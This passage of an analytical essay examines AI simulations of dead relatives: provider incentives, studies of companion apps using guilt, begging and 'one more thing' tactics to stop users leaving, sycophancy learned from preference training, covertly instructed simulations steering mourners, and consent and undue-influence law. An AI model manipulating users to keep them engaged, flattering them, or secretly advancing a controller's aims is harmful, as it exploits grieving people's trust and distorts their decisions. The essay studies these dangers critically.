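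Li and Lan had no comparison group of mourners without a chatbot, so the woman who was forgetting her father's sternness might have forgotten it just as quickly with a photo album. Researchers could run an experiment with parents who are still alive and have agreed to it, since planting false memories of dead parents would be cruel. For a month, some adult children would talk to a simulation of their mother that mixed a few invented stories with true ones. Others would hear the same stories from a brother or sister, and a third group would hear none. The researchers would then test what each group believed, and the mothers would tell their children which stories were false. The experiment might underestimate the effect on mourners, because people whose mother is alive can phone her and ask.

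## Who controls the simulation and what they stand to gain

The argument's fourth premise is that whoever controls a simulation may have interests other than the user's. Martin's instructions, for example, all favored a cheap sale to him, whereas randomly invented memories of Helen's father would have misled her in no particular direction. Some controllers are bound to have such interests, since companies need revenue and relatives compete over inheritances. The more important questions are whether they can steer the replies, whether any of them have done so, and what would stop them.

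### What providers can sell

The simplest way for a provider to earn money is to charge the user. *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (小金牙, 2026) lists HereAfter AI's prices as $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once. These plans create different incentives, because further conversation after a one-time payment only costs the company money, while under a subscription the company loses income whenever a user feels ready to stop. One user in the article is less inclined to renew because he feels he can gradually let go.

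The business has been hard to sustain. HereAfter announced in July 2026 that it was closing, and its users must now email the company to get their recordings back. StoryFile, which owed creditors about $4.5 million according to Fortune (2024), sought bankruptcy protection in 2024 but is still operating. Eternos has renamed itself Uare.ai and now markets mainly to living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double. A company short of money has more reason to look for other ways to earn from mourners who already use its service.

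Advertising is an obvious way for providers to profit from a simulation. In NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025), Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, rejected the idea of a simulated grandmother promoting products but was "absolutely interested" in commercial breaks during conversations. He also said that avatars could "probe for information" useful to advertisers, such as a user's favorite athlete. Users would recognize a commercial break as advertising, but a simulated grandmother's question about sports would sound like ordinary affection. Quinn was describing possibilities, and no provider is known to have tried either practice with a simulated relative.

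The best-known example of a dead relative advertising a product is fictional. It comes from one of three scenarios that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska wrote as design fiction, a method in which researchers invent products and tell stories about them to expose problems. The two researchers invented all three services but consider such products technically possible and legal.

In the first scenario, a 35-year-old woman called Bianca uses a service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She can't afford the €50 monthly fee, so she chooses the free version, which includes occasional advertisements. The simulation copies Laura's accent, dialect and even her typing errors, and at first Bianca is impressed. One evening, after her free trial of the premium version has ended, she is making carbonara from Laura's recipe when the simulation advises her to order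 a portion from a delivery service instead. Laura would never have suggested this. Bianca now sees the simulation as a corporate puppet and wants to say goodbye to it properly, but MaNana lets her delete her account, not the simulation.

Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that strong emotional bonds with simulations will make people "particularly vulnerable to manipulation", but in his story the advertisement fails because it is so out of character for Laura. A cleverer advertiser would have Laura recommend a brand of eggs for the carbonara, and Bianca might buy them without suspicion.

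A provider can also profit from what users reveal. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, interviewed in *How AI is changing the face of grief* (Molloy, 2026), warns that when mourners move their silent conversations with the dead to a simulation, a company owns what they say and can use it to "sway our attention and our spending". According to King's College London, some services asked the researchers who tried them for more information about themselves. The questions may have served only to improve the imitation, but users can't tell whether their answers are also used for something else.

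The makers of companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, already have this incentive. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, explains that longer chats give these companies more data to improve their products or share with advertisers. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly for not clearly telling users what data it collected, why, or who received it. The fine is evidence that a company handled intimate conversations badly, but it doesn't show that anyone used a mourner's secrets to sell her something.

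Social networks have a further reason to simulate the dead. *Want to live forever?* (Munis, 2026) reports that the patent Meta received in December 2025 covers a system that could respond to other users on a dead person's behalf and simulate calls with them. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in the patent that inactive accounts affect other users' experience, and that the effect is "much more severe and permanent" after a death. The psychologist Elaine Kasket thinks this suggests that user death is "like an engagement problem". The law firm Reed Smith notes that the patent includes a permission framework. Meta said it had no plans to develop the patent. Microsoft said the same of its own patent, which one of its managers called "disturbing". The patents show a possible motive, but they don't show that either company has acted on it.

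### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence that commercial chatbots work against what their users want comes from companion apps. It is relevant here because many people simulate relatives on these platforms, which are cheaper and easier to use than specialized services, according to *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". On five apps, they classified 37.4% of the replies as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth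 app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose.

These figures don't show that the companies planned the replies. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive boyfriend character who won't let anyone leave may be following a script another user wrote. But a companion app can let users leave, as Flourish does.

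To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
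|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

The promise of one more thing was the most effective tactic. It increased the time people stayed by about one standard deviation, compared with 0.38 for begging. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, and people who received it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who received a neutral goodbye. In 250 conversations where people replied to a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, including some who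 reassured the chatbot.

Jessie was a stranger, and a simulated mother might be harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, and they had doubted it would, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. A user who feels guilty about rarely visiting her mother already has that relationship. She may also be slower to take offense. Begging that seems creepy from Jessie could sound like a mother who always hated goodbyes, and some of the mourners Xygkou and colleagues interviewed excused a simulation's mistakes as part of the dead person's character.

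Similar behavior occurs in longer relationships with chatbots. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had used romantic AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and none of the companions imitated a dead relative.

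Both studies are about keeping people in a conversation, and getting someone to stay another 80 seconds is very different from getting them to sell a house. But if whoever controls the simulation has some other aim, every extra conversation gives them another chance to pursue it.

### Steering that nobody chose

A chatbot can become manipulative even if the company behind it never writes manipulative lines. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. People choose the better of two replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the second model. Because people often prefer replies that flatter or agree with them, the chatbot learns to do both, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. De Freitas and colleagues warn that sycophancy can satisfy users in the short term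 while distorting what they believe.

Suppose Helen tells the simulation that she is sick of arguing with Martin and just wants the house gone. It could reply, "Get a valuation first, love, and let him grumble," or "You've done enough, love. Let him have it." In that moment, she would probably prefer the second. If the model was trained on ratings from thousands of people who preferred soothing replies to awkward ones, it is more likely to give the second, even if none of those people were talking to a simulated father. That advice favors Martin, even though he gave no instructions and nobody at the company knows he exists.

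Developers can instead reward the model for engagement, such as the number of messages a user sends or whether she comes back the next day. The model could then learn a trick like Jessie's promise of one more thing without any employee noticing. A trick learned in training is much harder to find than one staff put in the written instructions, where somebody could read it and take it out.

Training for approval might lead a simulated father to agree that Helen should sell the house tonight, and training for engagement might lead him to keep her wondering for weeks. Neither kind of training rewards the model when she makes a good decision. Helen may not learn what the house was worth until a similar one sells the following spring, long after she has rated the conversation.

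Researchers don't seem to have measured how strongly either kind of training affects simulated relatives, but the mechanism is well known in ordinary chatbots, and most simulations run on the same models.

### Would abuse destroy the business?

Providers can reply that trust is their main asset. A woman who discovers that a company has made the simulation of her mother advertise products will probably leave and warn her friends. Quinn rejected product endorsements for this reason, saying they would put him off as a consumer and damage the company's reputation. The goodbye experiments partly support him, since begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, people whose chatbot covertly argued against their views also became less willing to keep using it.

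But customers can't punish tactics they don't notice. Promising people one more thing kept them on the app longest, yet it made them no more inclined to quit or to criticize the app to others. Customers may also get used to practices that now seem outrageous. James Hutson, a researcher at Lindenwood University, told NPR that advertising by simulations could become normal, as commercials did on paid streaming services.

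Leaving is also harder than with most products. If Helen cancels a music service, she can find the same songs elsewhere, but another company's simulation of her father would speak differently and have no record of her months of conversation with the first one. A grief specialist cited by 小金牙 says that losing access can feel like losing the person again. A company close to bankruptcy also has less reason to protect its long-term reputation.

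Companies' need to keep users' trust therefore protects users fairly well from a simulated grandmother who reads out advertisements, but poorly from one whose advice is slightly slanted. The large companies behind general chatbots have more to lose from a scandal and probably earn little from simulated relatives, so they seem unlikely to manipulate users deliberately. If they do earn little, they may also never check whether their training has made simulated parents too agreeable.

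### Relatives

A relative who controls the simulation may want the house, a family reconciliation, or a sister to move home and look after their mother. They can steer the replies with secret instructions like Martin's or by selecting the data. Martin could upload 200 messages in which their father thanked him and leave out 50 about unpaid loans. The simulation would then tend to favor him, and if Helen read the instructions and the messages, she would find nothing false in them.

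Relatives often start these simulations. Tom Divon and Christian Pentzold studied more than 50 cases in which people used AI to recreate the dead. Divon told 404 Media that most began with families, advocacy groups, museums or startups (*Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*).

Some relatives use simulations openly to persuade the public. Joaquin Oliver died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and his parents made an avatar of him that argued for tougher gun laws in a 2025 interview with the journalist Jim Acosta. His father, Manuel, called it "just another advocacy tool". The parents also use the avatar themselves. According to Freethink's *AI deadbots can keep “you” around after death*, Manuel spends hours talking to it, and his wife, Patricia, loves to hear it say "I love you, Mommy." Viewers of the interview could take the parents' cause into account, which Helen can't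 do with Martin's.

Chris Pelkey's avatar had a more powerful audience: the judge sentencing Pelkey's killer. After hearing the avatar forgive the killer, the judge said, "I feel that that was genuine," then imposed the maximum sentence. The avatar may have moved him, but it evidently didn't make him lenient.

A relative with good intentions can also lose control of what a simulation says. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's second scenario, also fictional, a dying woman, Anna, and her husband, John, use an app called Paren't to prepare a simulation of her for their eight-year-old son, Sam. Anna uploads her messages and recordings, and adjusts the replies herself. After the funeral, John tells Sam that he can chat with his mother whenever he likes. When Sam refers to her in the past tense, the simulation corrects him and tells him that she will always be there. Later it describes an upcoming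 meeting in person. John thinks Sam is comforted and doesn't notice that he is confused.

No relative is known to have secretly used a simulation to get money or property, but such a case would be hard to discover. The victim would think the advice reflected the dead person's wishes, and the evidence would be in an online account the relative controls.

### The dead person's own plans

People who prepare their own simulations may want to comfort their families, but they may also want to keep influencing their families' decisions. They can choose which stories to record, and they can give a generative system instructions such as "Tell the children never to sell the house."

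In the third fictional scenario, Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes a simulation of himself with a service called Stay. A few days after his funeral, his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the invitation and keeps getting reminders, including emails that the simulation writes. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but they later exhaust her, and she feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted this. When she asks Stay to deactivate the simulation, the company refuses because Henry prepaid for 20 years.

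Real donors such as Michael Bommer have made simulations for their families, but the unwanted emails and the 20-year contract are invented. Donors can pressure their families without deceiving anyone, since the wishes are their own, but they can't revise those wishes after they die. Helen's father, for example, might leave an instruction to keep the house. If the roof then needed $60,000 of repairs, he might have changed his mind, but the simulation would keep repeating the instruction every time she raised the subject.

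### Fraudsters

Fraudsters want money and have no long-term reputation to protect. They already use cloned voices of living people. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a marketing professor who says that a familiar voice lowers people's defenses. Fraudsters also seek out recent widows. *'It's so disgusting'* (O’Connell) describes a widow who lost $7,000 after scammers told her that her late husband had evaded taxes, though they did not imitate him.

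No fraud using a dead relative's voice has been reported so far, though people fear it. One reason may be that a woman would know a phone call from her dead husband was fake, whereas a call from a living daughter who says she is in trouble could be real. A fraudster could get around this by faking a recording, supposedly made before the husband died, in which he asks his wife to repay an old friend.

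A fraudster might do even better by taking over a simulation that a widow already uses, because she expects to hear from it. Browning reports that the companion platform Muah.ai disclosed in October 2024 that a hacker had stolen a huge database of users' conversations. The hacker isn't reported to have changed what the companions said, but a fraudster could learn from conversations like these what a mourner feels guilty about and whom she trusts.

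### Users who write their own instructions

People who simulate a relative on a general chatbot usually write the instructions themselves. They mostly want comfort, but they may also want permission for a decision. If Helen is tired of the house and her simulated father tells her to wait, she can add to the instructions that he always hated dithering and ask again. Li and Lan's interviewees corrected replies that sounded wrong, but nobody has studied how often users keep asking until they get the advice they want.

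The fourth premise is weakest here, because the simulation advises the same person who controls it. Even so, what Helen wants tonight may conflict with what she will want next year, and a model trained for approval will tend to favor what she wants tonight. She can also use the simulation's output to influence someone else. If she sends Martin a screenshot in which their father says the house should go to the highest bidder, she becomes the controller, and Martin has to decide how much weight to give his father's supposed opinion.

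## What the dead can consent to

Martin never asked his father for permission to simulate him. Services that record people while they are alive can ask, but most of the people whom users simulate on general chatbots died before anyone raised the question. The Cambridge ethicist Tomasz Hollanek points out in Polskie Radio's *Ethicist’s warning on ‘digital afterlife’ tools* (2025) that nobody can obtain consent from the dead. Martin deceived Helen, so she has a complaint against him whatever their father would have said. Whether their father has one too depends on whether the dead can be harmed.

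### Can anyone harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not here, and once it is here we do not exist. Applied to what happens afterwards, the argument goes like this:

1. An event can harm a person only if the person exists when it happens.
2. A dead person no longer exists.
3. So nothing that happens after a death can harm the person who died.

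People who believe in an afterlife will reject the second step. Anyone who accepts both steps must also accept that a simulation of Helen's father could express opinions he despised without harming him. Epicurus himself left a will that provided for his school and for yearly celebrations of his birthday, which Cicero thought inconsistent with his views on death.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the first step. He held that to harm someone is to set back an interest, a stake the person has in how things turn out. He also distinguished the satisfaction of a want, which is a feeling, from its fulfillment, which only requires that the wanted thing happen. If people in a distant town spread lies about you and you never hear of them, your interest in a good name is set back even though you feel nothing. Feinberg thought the same could be true of lies spread after your death.

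In *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), Ernest Partridge objected that an interest has to belong to somebody. A person slandered in a distant town is still alive and might lose a job over it, but after a death, nobody is left for whom the good name can matter. Partridge thought that people who talk of harming the dead are projecting the concerns of the living onto them. He still believed people should keep promises to the dead. Most of us care what happens after we die, so we all have reason to want a society that honors such promises.

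George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) argues that the interest belongs to the person who was alive years before, and that this living person is the victim. A later event can't change the past, but it can make something true about it. Pitcher, writing while Reagan was president, gave the example that if the world were destroyed during the next president's term, it would already be true of Reagan that he was the second-to-last president. Similarly, if Helen's father worked for 40 years to keep his children on good terms, and a simulation of him then turns them against each other, it was true all along that his efforts would fail. Feinberg adopted this answer in *Harm to Others*, published the same year.

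The answer is coherent, but people still disagree about whether something can be bad for someone if it never affects any moment of their life. That disagreement is probably too basic to settle by further argument.

Suppose Helen's father wrote in a notebook that he never wanted a computer to speak for him. Martin reads the notebook, throws it away and builds the simulation, and nobody ever finds out. An Epicurean would say that Martin has done nothing to his father. Feinberg and Pitcher would say that he has harmed him. Partridge would say that the act by itself harms nobody but breaks a practice that everyone relies on. If Helen had found the notebook, the three positions would be much closer in practice, because even an Epicurean can support a rule of respecting such refusals. Without that rule, the living would worry about what others might do with them after they die.

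Usually there is no notebook, and on Feinberg's view we then look to the other things the person cared about. Helen's father may never have thought about chatbots, but he may have cared a great deal about treating his two children fairly, and Martin's hidden line sets back that interest. He may also have hated the idea of Helen sitting alone in the evenings, in which case an honest simulation might serve his interests without his permission. On this view, consent is the best evidence of what he wanted, and the lack of it isn't itself the harm.

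### Four permissions in one signature

A sign-up form might read, "I allow the company to use my recordings to create and operate my digital likeness." A donor who signs it could be agreeing to any of four things.

| Permission | What it allows | What Helen might hear |
|---|---|---|
| To be remembered | Relatives replay or quote what he really said | His recorded story of how he met her mother |
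| To be imitated | Software writes new sentences in his manner | "Goodnight, love. Mind that back step." |
| To give new advice | Software attributes to him opinions on questions he never considered | "$300,000 is fair, with that roof." |
| To promote something | Somebody uses his likeness for a product, a cause, a candidate or a relative | "I'd be glad for Martin to have it." |

The donor knows roughly what being remembered involves, because he has already said the words. He can also judge an imitation by trying it while he is alive, as Jason Gowin did with Robo-Dad.

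A person who agrees to be simulated after death can't inspect the advice the avatar will give, because the questions haven't come up yet. Puzio (2023), in *When the Digital Continues After Death*, argues that a person's opinions belong to a particular time and setting, so an avatar's later statements would probably not match what the person would think by then. That seems too sweeping, since a man who hated waste for 60 years would very likely have gone on hating it. But his consent only authorizes a company to guess what he would think, and doesn't make the guess accurate.

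A simulation that gives new advice can be compared to a power of attorney, the document by which one person authorizes another to act for them. When a daughter signs a contract under her father's power of attorney, everyone can see that she made the decision, and they can ask her why. Her power also ends when he dies. The simulation matters most after he dies, and its advice appears under his name.

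Using a simulation of a dead person for promotion needs separate permission because somebody else benefits. Puzio warns that people could use avatars of the dead for "specific statements or goals" and concludes that the dead need protection. Agreeing to one goal doesn't imply agreeing to another. A woman who would happily let her voice be used to raise money for the hospice that cared for her might be appalled at its use in an advertisement for a funeral insurer.

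Researchers have seldom asked people what they would allow. The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki did so in a survey of 222 American adults, reported in *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024). Respondents read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident, and whose parents and friend were thinking of bringing her back digitally. 58% found this acceptable if she had agreed to it in life, and 3% if she had refused. 59% rejected the idea of their own digital resurrection.

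Consent evidently matters a great deal to people, though about four in ten disapproved even when the woman had given it. The sample was small, and the story left out the most common situation, in which the dead person never stated a preference. "Digital resurrection" also combines all four permissions, so some of the 59% might have been happy for their grandchildren to play back recordings, and some of those who agreed might have refused to appear in advertisements. Still, assuming that a dead relative "wouldn't have minded" being simulated goes against what most of these respondents said about themselves.

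### A mother who disapproves of the marriage

A donor who gives all four permissions has decided only what others may do with her likeness. Suppose that Ruth, the invented piano teacher who called everyone "pet", prepared her own simulation before she died. Her son Daniel was seeing a woman, Clare, whom Ruth thought unreliable, so Ruth added an instruction: "If he talks about marrying Clare, put him off." A year after the funeral, Daniel mentions an engagement. The simulation replies, "There's no rush, pet." Over the following weeks, it asks whether Clare has found a steady job yet and tells him how long Ruth waited for the right man.

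The disapproval is really Ruth's, and nobody has stolen her voice, which makes this case better than Martin's, assuming he made up their father's wish. Parents don't need permission to have opinions about their children's partners. If Ruth had left a letter explaining her doubts about Clare, Daniel might have been hurt, but she would have done nothing improper.

The law even allows the dead to pressure the living openly. In 1974 an Ohio court upheld the will of David Shapira, which left one of his sons a share of the estate only if the son married a Jewish woman within seven years. Many people find such conditions objectionable, but the son knew what his father wanted and what he would lose by refusing. He was also able to challenge the condition in court.

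Daniel knows none of this. He thinks he is hearing what his mother would say about his news, but he is hearing the result of an instruction she gave before there was any news. Ruth's consent can't make up for his not knowing, because people can only waive their own claims. She can agree to let software copy her voice, but she can't agree on her adult son's behalf to let it secretly influence him, any more than she could have when she was alive.

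Daniel consented to a conversation with an imitation of his mother, but nobody told him that she had given it instructions. If it had said at the start, "Your mother asked me to tell you that she had doubts about Clare," he could have decided whether he wanted to hear more. He could also have asked himself whether the doubts were out of date. Ruth's may have been about Clare's drinking, which Clare has since given up, a change Ruth could have noticed if she were alive.

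The donor's consent can justify passing on her opinion, but not using a hidden method to make the user accept it. The user also has a say in whether to hear from the donor at all. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska and Hollanek wrote the scenario about a father's secret 20-year subscription. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska said his children "should have a right to decide" whether to grieve in this way.

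### Simulations made for the public

The best-documented simulations that promote something are public ones. None of the people in these five cases is known to have given permission.

| Who was simulated | Date | Maker | Audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Pelkey, shot in 2021 | May 1, 2025 | His sister | A judge in Arizona | The judge gave the longest sentence available; an appeals court threw it out in 2026 |
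| Joaquin Oliver, killed at school in Parkland in 2018 | August 4, 2025 | His parents | Viewers of a journalist's online show | Wide attention and a backlash |
| M. Karunanidhi, Indian party leader, died 2018 | January 23, 2024 | A startup, for a party event | Guests at a book launch | His party's alliance won all 39 of the state's seats that year |
| J. Jayalalithaa, leader of the rival party, died 2016 | February 24, 2024 | Her party | Voters | Her party won none of them |
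| H. Vasanthakumar, member of parliament, died 2020 | Before the 2024 election | His son's campaign | Voters in his old constituency | The son kept the seat |

#### Christopher Pelkey

Stacey Wales, Pelkey's sister, had trouble writing her own statement for the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who shot her brother at a red light. "I couldn't help hear his voice in my head," she said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), and this gave her the idea for the video. The court also received nearly 50 written statements and ten spoken ones, according to Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025).

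The video contained real footage of Pelkey as well as the synthetic figure, which introduced itself as a version of him recreated with AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure also called the video "a true representation" of who he was and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video, in which the simulated brother talked of forgiveness. The family had asked for the maximum sentence, and Lang noticed the difference. "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," he said of the simulated brother. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defense for seven, and Lang imposed ten and a half.

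If the video influenced the sentence, it may have made it longer, despite the forgiveness it expressed. Lang could have heard the forgiveness and set it aside. Or the video may have made Pelkey so vivid and likable that killing him seemed to deserve a longer term. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge, which suggests that her brother's supposed wishes would be hard to separate from her own purpose.

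Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike recreation gave the words undue authority. He had not objected at the hearing, so the Arizona Court of Appeals could step in only for fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It also matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother had read in court. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family pointed out that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

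On September 30, 2026, the court upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. It did not object to the real footage, but the synthetic part presented "the imaginings of the victim's sister" as the victim's own thoughts. The court compared it with an earlier murder case, in which a judge had seen photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit of what was permissible, but they showed something that had happened. The court wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. The opening announcement didn't help, because the figure went on to call itself a true representation, and the court wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

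The ruling rests on fairness to Horcasitas, not on any right of Pelkey's. On Feinberg's view, Pelkey may even have benefited, if he was as forgiving as his family says and would have wanted Horcasitas to know it. But his brother had already read out words Pelkey wrote himself, which needed only the first of the four permissions and did not require anyone to imagine what Pelkey would say.

#### Joaquin Oliver

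*The voices of kids murdered in the Parkland mass shooting* (Spencer, 2024) reported that campaigners had used AI copies of Parkland victims' voices in automated calls to lawmakers who supported the National Rifle Association. Joaquin Oliver's parents later built an avatar of him from things he had written, said and posted online, according to Semafor, and invited Jim Acosta to interview it.

Jim Acosta asked Joaquin's avatar for its solution to gun violence. It favored stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement, and spoke of "building a culture of kindness and understanding", as quoted in Fox News' *Jim Acosta, James Carville worry Trump will try to fix 2026 midterms*. Almost any chatbot could have given this answer. Joaquin's posts may show what he cared about, but they can't contain his view of the national argument that followed his death.

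Acosta told Joaquin's father, "I really felt like I was speaking with Joaquin," according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Ex-CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of deceased Parkland shooting victim*. A viewer whose comment received 900 likes, quoted by The Daily Beast, told Acosta, "You’re interviewing ChatGPT, not Joaquin Oliver." Neither reaction shows that anyone changed their mind about guns. Acosta called the avatar's answer a great idea, but he might have said the same if Joaquin's father had given it.

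#### Resurrected politicians in India

The Indian cases all come from the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Karunanidhi had led one of its two main parties for decades. In January 2024 a simulation of him, in his familiar dark glasses and yellow shawl, appeared on a large screen at the launch of a colleague's memoir and praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, then the state's chief minister. A month later the rival party released a recording in Jayalalithaa's cloned voice, asking people to support the man who now led it. Vasanthakumar's son, Vijay Vasanth, went furthest, with a campaign video in which a simulation of his dead father asked voters to choose him.

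The election results do not prove that the technique works or that it fails, because both sides used it and many other things decided the outcome. Vasanth had already won his father's seat in 2021.

These endorsements are also the clearest examples of the fourth permission, because the person being recommended, or their party, is responsible for the recommendation. Karunanidhi had promoted his son Stalin's career, so the praise was at least plausible. But Karunanidhi died in 2018, so he couldn't have had an opinion on how Stalin governed from 2021 onwards.

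### Whose message was it?

Nobody gave similar audiences the same words from the family, so we can't tell whether the dead person's authority moved these audiences. The Pelkey case may come close to that comparison by accident. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her brother's script herself at the new sentencing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. But a shorter sentence from Lang this time would not show that the change of speaker made the difference, because he has already seen the video and knows what the appeals court thought of his reaction to it.

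Some messages change meaning when someone else delivers them. Wales can forgive Horcasitas for what he did to her, but only her brother could forgive him for the shooting itself. When she reads the script in her own voice, "I forgive you" becomes "I believe he would have forgiven you", which is a prediction, and a defense lawyer or a judge can ask what it is based on. An endorsement changes even more. Vijay Vasanth tells voters nothing by calling himself the best candidate, and his father's recommendation is worth something only if it comes from his father.

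The gun control message depends much less on who gives it. Manuel and Patricia Oliver lost their son Joaquin, and people would listen to them without an avatar. Using his voice may have gained them attention and lost them some sympathy.

Judge Lang spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", as if Pelkey himself had expressed it. But in the same hearing he thanked the family, who wanted the maximum sentence, for letting Chris "speak from his heart as you saw it", according to Newsday, showing he knew that he was hearing the family's idea of Pelkey.

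### Families have always spoken for their dead

Wales and the Olivers can fairly say that they did nothing new. Relatives choose the words on a headstone and tell mourners what the dead person would have wanted. Courts already invite them to describe a victim who can't attend. Horcasitas could speak at his own sentencing, and if nobody may speak for Pelkey, the man he killed goes unheard. *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, an essay on Libertarian Guide, calls the video a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits. Wales compared the video to photography, which courts took years to accept. She also rejected the complaint that the video was too emotional, since a family has only a couple of hours to convey a whole life to a stranger.

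There is no good reason to forbid a sister from saying what her brother would have wanted. She may know it better than anyone, though like any witness she can be wrong.

The objection is to the form of her statement. When a eulogist says "Dad would have forgiven him", listeners know they are hearing the speaker's opinion, and can consider how well the speaker knew him and what the speaker wants. When the dead man's own face says "I forgive you", the words no longer show that they are someone else's opinion. The objection doesn't apply to a photograph of Pelkey with his family, which may be chosen to flatter him but shows an occasion when he was there.

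As a defender could point out, nobody in that courtroom was fooled, since the video was labeled as a simulation and carried his sister's name. Yet an experienced judge who knew how it was made still called the forgiveness genuine. Knowing who wrote a speech doesn't seem to be enough to keep the author in mind when someone else appears to deliver it.

Wales at least worked openly, with a defense lawyer in the room and a court of appeals to correct the result. Private simulations have neither safeguard, and Helen's conversations never mention Martin. The obvious fix is to name him in every sentence, as in "Martin says your father wanted him to have the house." That wording would require only Martin's consent, which he would be unlikely to give.

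## What courts decided when mediums delivered messages from the dead

Court records describe people who gave up valuable property because of words attributed to a dead relative, though no experiment has confirmed or ruled out this effect. In the nineteenth century many people took up spiritualism, the belief that the dead communicate with the living through people called mediums. Some believers gave away or bequeathed large sums because they thought a dead husband or wife had told them to. When they regretted it, or their families objected, judges had to decide whether to let the gifts stand. The judges mostly relied on undue influence, a doctrine that English courts had developed in disputes about guardians, priests and parents.

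### How courts find undue influence

Courts normally uphold a foolish gift if the giver knew what she was doing. Undue influence is an exception, because a person can know what she is doing and still be following somebody else's will. In 1807 the English judge Lord Eldon said the question was "how the intention was produced".

The leading modern account of undue influence is Lord Nicholls's opinion in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was hearing the cases of wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Nicholls describes two kinds of misconduct. The first is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Lawyers call this actual undue influence, and the person alleging it must prove it. The second is taking unfair advantage of influence gained over someone through a relationship. This requires no threat, since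 someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes.

An abuse of trust is hard to prove, because it usually happens in private and leaves no threatening letters behind. Courts therefore shift the burden of proof once the claimant has shown two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other person, or the other person had gained ascendancy over her.
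2. Their relationship doesn't readily explain the transaction.

The court then presumes undue influence, and the person who benefited has to produce evidence that the giver acted freely. Nicholls's example is an 1881 case in which a father in financial trouble got his children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children were still partly under their father's control and knew little about business, so the father had to show that they had acted freely. He never came to court, and the children won.

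Without the second requirement, courts would have to treat every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect. The worse the transaction is for the weaker person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

Courts presume that parents have influence over their children, doctors over their patients and lawyers over their clients, so claimants in these cases don't have to prove it. They don't presume that husbands have influence over their wives, because there is nothing strange about a wife making her husband a large gift. Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, adds that courts have also presumed influence by spiritual advisers over their followers, though judges now usually examine the particular relationship.

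### Innocent recipients and outside advice

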